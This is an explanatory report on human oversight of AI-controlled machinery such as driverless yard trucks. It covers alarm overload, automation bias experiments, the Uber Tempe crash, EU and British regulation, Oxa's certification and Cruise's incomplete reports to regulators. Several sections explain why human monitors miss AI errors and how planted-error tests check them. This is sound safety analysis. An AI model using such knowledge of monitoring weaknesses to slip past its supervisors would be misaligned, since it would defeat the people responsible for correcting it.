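In the strictest sense, a human-in-the-loop system waits for a person to approve each action. The operators of the Yokkaichi chemical plant worked this way before the learned controller took over the valves. With about 15 minutes between adjustments, they had time to consider each recommendation, but to judge it properly they also needed the same readings as the controller and a good idea of what each valve would do. A person could not approve a yard truck's braking this way, because its detector processes ten images a second.

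A human on the loop lets the system act and intervenes when something goes wrong. The supervisor has from the moment the danger becomes visible until the last moment when stopping still helps. Suppose a supervisor watches the yard truck over a video link, and the brakes begin to take effect two seconds after a person appears. At 10 km/h, with the person walking towards the truck, the two would have to be about 13 metres apart when the person appears, compared with just under 8 metres for the automatic monitor. The supervisor needs a live view, the truck's speed and planned path, and knowledge of where its detector is weak. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) reserves this arrangement for low-risk systems, but developers of automated cars rely on it whenever they put a safety driver behind the wheel.

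Someone who reviews a system's actions afterwards has days or weeks to do it. They need the recorded images, the model's outputs and the correct answers, both for the alarms and for a random sample of ordinary cases. Their review comes too late to protect the worker in the recording, but it can reveal that the detector is slow to find people at dusk, which a supervisor watching one truck would probably miss.

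### One real alarm in 112

A monitor can direct a supervisor's attention, but when errors are rare, most of its alarms are false. Suppose a model is wrong on one output in 10,000. A monitor catches 90 per cent of the errors and flags 1 per cent of the correct outputs. A million outputs then look like this:

| Output | Number | Flagged by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 90 |
| Correct | 999,900 | 9,999 |
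| All | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

The chance that an alarm is real is

P(wrong | alarm) = 90 / 10,089 = 0.9 per cent

or about one in 112. At one output a second, the supervisor receives about 36 false alarms an hour and a real one every three hours, with an average of 99 seconds to deal with each.

Control rooms in the process industries have long experience with this problem. Their main guide is EEMUA 191, published by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association and now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024). According to *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005), the guide recommends less than one alarm per ten minutes in normal operation and classes one or two as manageable. *Alarm management by numbers*, from the control-system maker Emerson, adds that EEMUA 191, the American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 all set the long-term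 maximum at 12 alarms an hour. The monitor in the example would produce three times that maximum and six times the recommended rate, on top of any other alarms the supervisor receives.

Operators in real plants often receive more alarms than recommended. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the recommended 144 alarms a day with averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. The 2005 study found that about a third of 37 operator consoles met the recommendation and another quarter stayed within the manageable range.

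The average alarm rate also understates the load on operators at the busiest times. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lead process safety metrics* gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, which operators cannot handle effectively. If the 36 alarms an hour arrived at random, about six ten-minute periods a day would exceed that limit. In practice they would cluster when the model is most likely to be wrong, for instance on a foggy morning.

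For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about one correct output in 11,000, but the most selective monitor in the runway experiment rejected correct answers on 6.6 per cent of all images. Software therefore has to handle individual alarms, for example by slowing the truck. The supervisor could receive alarms only for patterns that call for a decision, such as three automatic stops at the same crossing within an hour. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), advises that every alarm should have a defined response and leave operators enough time to carry it out, but a warning that the model may be wrong has no defined response.

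### Fading attention and skill

Even with few false alarms, people find it hard to watch for rare events. *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) defines the vigilance decrement as a rise in the probability of critical errors with time on a task. People also get worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer, according to the human-factors research cited in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). When a model improves and its errors become rarer, the remaining errors are therefore harder for a supervisor to catch.

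Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need when the automation fails. An operator who has not adjusted a valve by hand for four years may have to do so during a disturbance that the controller could not manage. The handover can make this harder. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, complains that current aircraft automation "dumps a difficult situation in the pilot's lap, without warning", whereas human pilots hand over control to each other explicitly, with the words "your airplane" and "my airplane".

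People also defer to a machine that is usually right. Automation bias means using the machine's answer instead of looking at the evidence. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to turn to other tasks when a system works reliably. If nothing goes wrong for some time, people can develop what Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness" in a 2010 review. People sometimes make the opposite mistake, trusting a system too little and overriding correct outputs.

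### Experiments with people who check AI

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervised an AI agent that wrote code for them. Each participant had six tasks. The code was correct in two, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in two. The researchers had told everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

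Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39 per cent). In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The share of hidden defects resolved rose with programming skill, from 17 per cent for beginners to 57 per cent for advanced programmers, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants who resolved a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, though repairing a defect also takes time. They also spent a larger share of the task without typing, 62 per cent compared with 43. Frequent clicks and keystrokes are therefore poor evidence that someone is checking carefully.

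A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They resolved 50 per cent of hidden defects in the task immediately after a failed check, but only 9 per cent when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only 11 tasks by six people, so it is imprecise. Every third task in the experiment had a hidden defect planted in it, whereas a supervisor in industry may wait weeks for an error. The research on rare signals suggests that such a supervisor would do worse.

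In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography experiment, participants interpreted images before and after seeing an AI's decision and a heat map. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). Seeing the AI's answer therefore made participants a worse check on its errors. It could still improve their average accuracy, since the AI would have to be wrong in about three cases out of four to cancel the gain.

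*Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct in order to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience of the radiologists | Correct ratings otherwise | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
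|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some people defer less readily to AI advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study with mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they trusted them less on average than the correct ones. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice and mostly on their own judgement. The dermatologists were specialists working on familiar images, while the nurses read short written cases. An error rate measured for one group and task is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another.

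### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out what the car's computers and cameras recorded.

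| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | None yet | None | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Car travels at 44 mph (71 km/h) |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | No reaction |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No reaction |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No reaction |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Stationary or along the next lane | No reaction |
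| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No reaction |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No reaction |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Car detects an emergency but holds back braking |
| 1 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alert sounds, car plans a gradual slowdown |
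| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Operator turns the wheel at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not track her movement across the road.

Uber's engineers deliberately delayed braking by one second because they worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the second began. The car covered about 19 metres in that time. By then a crash was unavoidable, and the system was designed not to use emergency braking only to soften an impact.

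The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Street lights lit the road, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and prevent the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and noted that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails.

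Uber had removed or neglected several safeguards that could have compensated for an inattentive operator. It restored or added them when it resumed testing in December 2018.

| Safeguard | Before the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking | Off whenever Uber's system was driving | On |
| Second operator in the car | Removed about five months earlier | Restored |
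| Checks on operators' attention | Supervisors rarely watched the cabin videos | Camera alerts the operator and reports to a supervisor |
| Safety management | No safety division or dedicated safety manager | Independent safety department |

Uber had switched off Volvo's systems because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber had also caught 18 operators on video breaking its phone rules.

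### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues argue that a supervisor is effective only if four conditions hold. The last column applies them to the operator in Tempe.

| Condition | Meaning | In Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a relevant difference | She could brake or steer at any time |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation and what would help | She was looking at her phone, and the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact |
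| Self-control | The person can choose an action, carry it out and stay attentive | She worked alone on a monotonous task |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk | She chose to watch a television show |

A company can influence all four. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of vehicles, which can be so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. Even a conscientious supervisor then lacks what Sterz and colleagues call self-control. Training with real system errors, expertise in the task and a well-designed job all help, while exhaustion, time pressure and conflicting duties do harm. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops, adds that satisfying work can also improve a supervisor's intentions.

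Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024, as Sterz and colleagues quote it, the people in charge must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
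- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

The duty takes effect on the same dates as the Act's record-keeping rules, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Machinery is again a special case.

Sterz and colleagues criticise the list as a loose collection. The requirement for a stop button is concrete, but the requirement to understand a system's limits is vague. The list also leaves out the system's inputs, which a supervisor may need to understand as much as its outputs. Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of the five measures. The programmers in the 2026 experiment knew that the automatic check was incomplete but still missed most of the hidden defects.

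### A barrier or someone to blame

Supporters of human oversight see the person as one more layer of protection. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who notices 80 per cent of hazards working with an AI that notices 60 per cent. A hazard gets through only if both miss it:

20% × 40% = 8%

By this calculation, even a mediocre AI reduces the share of missed hazards from 20 to 8 per cent. Sterz and colleagues cite practical evidence in favour of people. In some studies, operators caught errors made by automated systems. In work on conformal prediction, people made better decisions on certain tasks when they had to choose from the set of answers the model offered.

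But multiplying the two miss rates assumes that the person and the AI fail independently, an assumption that Littlewood and Rushby rejected for pairs of programs. Suppose the person's chance of missing a hazard rises from 20 to 80 per cent when the AI misses it, roughly as it did for the least experienced radiologists. If the AI misses 40 per cent of hazards, both miss 40% × 80% = 32 per cent, more than the 20 per cent the person would miss alone.

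Critics argue, as Sterz and colleagues report, that there is little evidence people can reliably supervise AI, and that a nominal supervisor helps to legitimise a flawed system. Companies often introduce AI because people make mistakes, then ask the same people to catch the AI's mistakes. In the Tempe crash, NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. These findings do not determine legal blame, since NTSB does not assign fault.

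The four conditions help settle this dispute in a particular case. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Someone who receives an alert 0.2 seconds before a collision cannot prevent it, and it would be unfair to blame them for failing to react. An organisation that wants to count a person as a barrier must therefore show that the person had a real chance to act.

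### Evidence for counting a person as a barrier

For the process industries, the British regulator HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. A company may achieve one in 100 if it takes exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training, and monitors the results. Suppose the yard truck's planner does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours and a supervisor fails to prevent harm one time in ten. Harm then follows once in 10,000 hours on average, which is still a hundred times too often for SIL 2. Even the one-in-ten figure would be optimistic if the supervisor had only two seconds to react.

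The requirements are stricter when a company claims that an alarm and the operator's response reduce a risk by a factor of more than ten. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* then treats the whole chain, from sensor to operator to valve, as a safety instrumented system. Under EEMUA 191, as HSE summarises it, such an alarm must be independent of the normal control system, stand out from other alarms and stay visible while it is active. The operator needs a simple, fixed written response, and the company must verify the workload and performance it claims. Digital Refining's *Demystifying alarm management standards* reports that some plants assume unrealistically reliable operators where alarm rates exceed the manageable maximum.

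For a remote supervisor of yard trucks, the safety case could contain claims like these:

| Claim | Evidence | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor notices a person the truck has missed | Tests with planted errors | A missed planted error |
| There is enough time to act | Measured response times, compared with the gap needed to stop | A response slower than two seconds |
| The workload is manageable | Alarm records | More than 12 alarms an hour |
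| The stop button works | Regular tests over the radio link | A failed or delayed stop |
| The supervisor does not share the model's blind spots | A separate camera in the yard | Both views blocked by the same fog or containers |

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes planting known errors in an AI's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. On the yard truck, the test could be a recorded scene in which the truck fails to react to a pedestrian. While the supervisor watches the recording, the real truck would have to stand still or a second person would have to watch it.

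By the same calculation as the rule of three, supervisors would have to catch 29 planted errors in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten. To show that they miss fewer than one in 100, they would have to catch 299 in a row. With 12 supervisors each given one planted error a week, the longer test would take almost six months, and the pooled result could still hide one supervisor who often misses errors. More frequent tests would be quicker but might overstate how well supervisors perform, since people in the programming experiment seemed more alert just after a visible failure.

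The company can also track how often supervisors disagree with the system. A falling rate may mean that the model has improved or that people have stopped checking, and the company can plant errors to help tell which. If attention is the problem, rotating people between tasks may help. Regular practice without the AI, such as driving a truck by hand for part of the week, addresses the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

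## Who is accountable, and for what

Sterz and colleagues ask whether a supervisor had the power and the knowledge to reduce a risk. This test is also useful for organisations. Several organisations share responsibility for a yard truck, and the one that sees a failure often cannot correct its cause.

### Six parties around one truck

Suppose an AI company supplies the detector and a machine builder installs it in the truck. An integrator connects the trucks to the yard's gates and radio network, and a logistics company runs the site. An independent assessor has certified the truck, and public authorities enforce the law. In the European Union, their positions are roughly as follows:

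| Party | What it can observe | What it can change | What it must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Training data, model and test results | The model | What its contract requires; dangerous defects, if it sells the model separately as a safety component |
| Machine builder | The design of the whole truck, and operating data that customers share | Design, operating limits and software | Dangerous defects and the corrective action taken |
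| Integrator | How the truck works with other equipment | Connections and settings | What its contract requires, unless it counts as a manufacturer |
| Site operator | Near misses, workers' habits and changes to the yard | Routes, speeds, training and whether the trucks run | Workplace accidents, under national law |
| Independent assessor | The documents and machines submitted to it | Its certificate | Refused, suspended and withdrawn certificates |
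| Regulator | Reports, inspections and documents it requests | Whether the truck may be sold or used | Dangerous products, to other authorities |

One company can hold several roles. A builder that trains its own detector is also the model supplier, and an integrator that makes several machines work as a single unit becomes the manufacturer of the combination.

The site operator is best placed to notice failures but least able to explain them. Its workers may know that the truck brakes late at dusk, and it can slow the truck down or park it, but it cannot tell whether the cause is the training data, the score threshold or the lens. The builder may know little more if the supplier keeps the model's details secret, as happened to one engineer in Heyn and colleagues' study.

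The supplier could find the cause but may never hear of the problem. Suppose 50 trucks are split evenly across 25 sites, and a fault causes one near miss per truck per year. Each site sees two a year and may put them down to bad luck. If every site reported them, the supplier would see about one a week and could check for a pattern, such as whether they all happened at dusk.

Regulators are usually the last to learn of an incident. The worker at crossing B was unharmed, so accident-reporting rules would probably not cover the event. EU countries do send the European Commission data on machinery accidents and serious "close calls", but only every five years, to help it decide which types of machine need stricter assessment.

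A contract can close some of these gaps. It could require the operator to report every near miss to the builder within a day, and the supplier to explain the detector's part in it within two weeks.

### Owning the safety case and stopping the truck

EU machinery law does not require a document called a safety case. The builder must assess the truck's risks and write its technical documentation, while the site operator, as an employer, must assess the risks of its workplace. No one is automatically responsible for a safety argument that covers the truck in the particular yard where it operates.

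The builder and the operator can divide accountability claim by claim. The builder would be accountable for the claim that the truck stops within 3.5 metres of detecting a person, and the operator for the claim that nobody stacks containers beside a crossing. The claim about detection at dusk is harder to assign, because the builder controls the detector and the operator controls the lighting. One named person has to be accountable for that claim and receive data from both companies, or each company may assume that the other is monitoring it.

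Many people should be able to stop the truck. A worker can press an emergency button, and the operator can take the whole fleet out of service. From 2027, EU law will also require autonomous mobile machinery to let a supervisor stop it remotely, where relevant. The builder can recall the trucks, and an authority can prohibit them. An assessor can interrupt sales by suspending its certificate, but it cannot switch off trucks already in the yard.

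Restarting needs a narrower rule than stopping. If the operator stopped the fleet because of late detections, the owner of the detection claim should have to show, before the fleet restarts, that the cause is gone or that a new restriction, such as driving only by day, makes the claim true again.

### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, software sold separately to perform a safety function counts as a safety component. Manufacturers must keep a machine's technical documentation for at least ten years. If they have reason to believe a machine does not comply, they must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. If the machine is dangerous, they must also immediately inform the national authorities.

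These duties depend on what the manufacturer knows. Manufacturers must test samples of machines already on the market when the risk warrants it and, if necessary, keep a register of complaints. Their general duties do not include systematically collecting performance data from machines in use.

Authorities can request the source code if they need it to check compliance. The European Union defines source code as the installed software in a programming language that is "unambiguous and understandable to humans". A neural network's weights hardly fit that description. The technical documentation for autonomous machinery must, where appropriate, describe the system's data, limitations and testing. An inspector would find out more about a learned detector from this documentation than from its code.

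Machine builders often assess their own products and declare them compliant. The Regulation requires assessment by an outside organisation, called a notified body, for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Wolny and colleagues read this as covering only models that continue to learn in use. On that reading, the requirement would not apply to the yard truck's frozen detector.

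The detector may need an outside assessment anyway. Devices that detect people are on a second list, and manufacturers can assess products on that list themselves only if they follow a harmonised standard. This is a European standard that the Commission has recognised for this purpose. As long as no such standard covers learned person detectors, manufacturers need a notified body to assess them.

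The rules on later changes also leave a gap. A company that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new protective devices that involve changing the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength. The technician who raised the required scans from 3 to 20 increased a risk, but restoring the old setting would remove the added risk without any new device, so the change might not count as substantial.

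### The AI Act's new timetable

The July 2026 European Union amendment that largely removed machinery from the AI Act also postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules cover products sold after this date |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
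| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to listed uses, such as safety components in gas, water and electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in products such as lifts and medical devices; equivalent requirements must apply to machinery |

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. Providers must systematically collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life, and must write a plan for doing so. The Commission was going to impose a standard template for these plans but will now publish a voluntary one.

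Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the AI system caused the incident or probably did, and within these limits after learning of it:

- 15 days in general
- 10 days for a death
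- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure

A near miss does not count as a serious incident, even if it reveals the same fault that later causes a death. The monitoring plan under Article 72 is therefore a better way to catch near misses.

Both articles formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply only from the later dates. Systems already on the market by then are largely exempt until someone significantly changes their design, and so are new units of the same model. A supplier that sells one unit of a learned controller for a gas network in November 2027 can keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk requirements.

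For machinery, the Commission must add the content of Articles 72 and 73 to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. For about 18 months before then, there will be no equivalent duty to monitor yard trucks sold under the new Regulation. After that, the duty will cover only high-risk AI, meaning safety components that require third-party assessment. Before the amendment, Wolny and colleagues pointed out that a new harmonised standard could take a person detector out of this category, and the amendment kept the test they described.

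The list of duties that the Commission must transfer omits two useful ones. Article 25 requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Article 26 requires the organisation using a system to suspend it if it may be dangerous, and to tell the provider about serious incidents. A machine builder will therefore have to negotiate its own access to the detector's test results and the operator's near-miss reports. Workplace law requires the operator to protect its staff from a dangerous truck, but the EU's main directive on the subject does not require the operator to tell the builder why it stopped the truck.

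The amendment also clarifies which AI counts as a safety component. Software that only improves performance or efficiency does not count, unless its failure would endanger people. The learned controller on the Yokkaichi distillation column saves steam, so under EU rules its status could depend on whether the separate interlocks would keep people safe if it failed.

### Liability for a defective model

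Regulators try to prevent harm, while product liability law determines who pays for it afterwards. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to adopt the new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853. To claim compensation under it, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to prove that anyone was negligent.

The Directive explicitly treats software as a product. A worker injured because of a defective detector can claim against both the machine builder and the detector's supplier. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects that appear after the sale if they result from its updates or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A supplier that knows its detector performs poorly at dusk therefore takes a legal risk by leaving the old version in service.

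A worker could hardly prove from outside that a neural network was defective. Under the Directive, courts can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it fails to do so, they must presume a defect, though the manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption. Courts can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A company that keeps incomplete logs may therefore weaken its own defence.

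The site operator is not normally liable under this Directive, because it did not make the truck. It may become liable if it substantially modifies the truck outside the manufacturer's control. Its ordinary responsibility for injured workers comes from national employment and insurance law.

### Britain's duty holders

British law emphasises who controls the risk. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act, employers must protect workers and others affected by their work "so far as is reasonably practicable". Designers, manufacturers and suppliers of work equipment have their own duty, which includes telling customers when they learn of a serious new risk. If prosecuted, a company must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

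Ignorance of the model would therefore be a weak defence for a British yard operator. A prosecutor could ask why the company did not lower the speed, test the truck with a dummy at dusk or choose a supplier that shared its test results. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expects employers to assess the risks of AI that affects safety, and its inspectors can prohibit dangerous work immediately. But employers have to report only deaths, certain injuries and illnesses, and a fixed list of dangerous occurrences, so they do not have to report a truck that stops half a metre from a worker.

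Ownership of the safety case is clearest in nuclear regulation, where it belongs to the company that holds the site licence, even if contractors wrote it. The licence conditions require the company to review the safety case periodically and to control modifications to the plant according to their importance for safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the licensee to be an "intelligent customer", with enough expertise to judge what suppliers deliver. A licensee that could not explain how a supplier's model had been tested would struggle to meet that expectation. ONR can also order a licensee to shut down a plant.

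The arrangement suits an industry with a few large operators. A logistics company with two driverless trucks cannot employ a team of machine learning specialists, so it depends more on the builder and the assessor. Britain and the EU also differ in emphasis, since EU employers have safety duties too and Britain also regulates products. The two systems overlap in Northern Ireland because the Windsor Framework lists EU machinery law, as a paper published by the Northern Ireland Assembly notes.

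### The certificate for Oxa's tractor

In December 2026 the British company Oxa announced that TÜV SÜD had certified its driverless terminal tractor, a vehicle that moves trailers around ports and yards, under the new Machinery Regulation. *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety* (Browning, 2026) reports that the assessment covered how the tractor perceives its surroundings and avoids collisions, as well as its cybersecurity. TÜV SÜD says the tractor is the first machinery it has certified in which AI performs safety functions.

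Oxa's certificate covers AI inside the safety function, which distinguishes it from the certificates reported for other driverless tractors. Tech.eu's *FERNRIDE becomes first in Europe to earn TÜV SÜD certification* (2025) reported an earlier certificate for the German company Fernride under the old Directive. TÜV SÜD (2025) described its work more cautiously, as an assessment of a safety and cybersecurity concept that paved the way for "further steps towards CE conformity". EVMagz reports that Embotech has also received a type-examination certificate for driverless tractors in fenced industrial areas.

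Oxa's founder, Paul Newman, told Browning that under the new rules, machinery relying on machine learning for safety "can no longer be self-declared" by its manufacturer. His reading is broader than that of Wolny and colleagues, who limit the automatic requirement for third-party certification to models that keep learning. A company that already has a certificate benefits if its competitors need one.

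Oxa accepts the manufacturer's responsibility for the complete vehicle, according to Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026). Customers therefore do not have to work out whether the software company or the vehicle builder must correct a fault. Site operators still have to assess the risks at their own facilities.

Little is public about monitoring after approval. Business Quarter mentions a cloud-based system for managing the fleet and tools for checking software releases before deployment. Neither article gives a failure rate, a threshold for stopping the fleet or a rule for when a retrained model needs a new assessment. Such a rule matters because the certificate applies to a specified configuration of the vehicle.

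The first tractors are going to Dubai, where the EU's reporting duties do not apply. An accident there would still matter in Europe if it gave Oxa reason to believe that the same model sold in the EU was unsafe.

### Should AI be in the safety function at all?

In EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), Michael Bearman argues that AI can make a warehouse more productive, but that the systems that protect people should be separate from it. The German accident insurers' preference for classic solutions is consistent with this view. Separation also simplifies accountability. If a laser scanner can always stop the truck, the operator does not need to understand the detector to know that the truck will stop.

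The argument for including AI is that faster trucks need to detect people from farther away. At 10 km/h, the yard truck needs a gap of about 7.8 metres to stop for someone walking towards it. At 25 km/h, it needs about 25 metres. Many safety-certified laser scanners guarantee detection only within about 10 metres, so a site can keep the trucks slow, keep people out, or rely on a camera model that can detect people farther away.

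Evidence is again a problem if safety relies on the model, because supporting SIL 2 with 95 per cent confidence would take three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. A certificate issued before the first commercial sale therefore has to rest mainly on the design. The two articles do not address the important question of whether a conventional sensor could still stop Oxa's tractor if the AI missed a person.

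Assessors lack a settled standard for learned safety functions. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on functional safety and AI, was still in development in 2025. It follows a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, and the group that maintains IEC 61508 is leading the work. Wolny and colleagues note that neither document provides for safety cases. Because an international technical specification is not a harmonised standard, following TS 22440 would not by itself create a legal presumption that a machine complies with EU law.

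### What Cruise left out

Regulators that use a company's data depend on the company to hand over all of it. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the taxi pull over, a fallback meant to clear the road. The taxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it did so.

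Cruise met officials the next day. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Staff planned to show officials the full video instead of describing the dragging, but connection problems interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written reports to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, also left it out.

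| Authority | Date | Action |
|---|---|---|
| California's motor vehicle department | October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and closer reporting |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine, with prosecution deferred |

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive officials in the meetings. But in the later criminal settlement, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

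Cruise's penalties came to about $2.1 million, which is small for a company of this kind. Losing its permits did far more damage. Cruise never resumed driverless passenger service, and General Motors stopped funding the company's robotaxis in December 2024.

The car had recorded what happened, so better logging would not have prevented this failure. A reporting rule could have helped by requiring the company to answer specific questions, such as whether the vehicle moved after the first impact. A duty to send the complete recording automatically to an outside body could also have helped, since nobody at the company would have had to decide what to mention.

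### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different way responsibility can be misplaced in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open. The operators misread the situation and received much of the blame, although the panel did not show the valve's actual position.

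The Tempe crash partly fits the idea. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The safety operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She deserved some of the blame, since she could have braked if she had been watching the road. But Uber had removed other safeguards, and she was the only one to face criminal charges.

Cruise is closer to a counterexample, because investigators looked beyond the people nearest to the accident. Cruise's early public statements stressed that a human driver had caused the first collision, which was true but drew attention away from what its own car did next. Because the taxi had no driver to blame, the penalties fell on the company, and Cruise dismissed nine senior managers. The Nimrod Review likewise criticised the people and companies responsible for the safety case, not the crew.

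Oxa has accepted responsibility for the whole vehicle, so someone with little control over its tractor is less likely to be blamed if it fails, though no accident has tested this. A remote supervisor or a small site operator could still be blamed if they have a formal duty to keep the yard safe but no way to judge the model.

The technician in the invented near miss at crossing B weakened a safeguard and would be easy to blame, but an investigator should also ask who complained about needless stops, why the builder let one person change a safety setting without a second approval, and whether the supplier already knew that its detector was slow at dusk.
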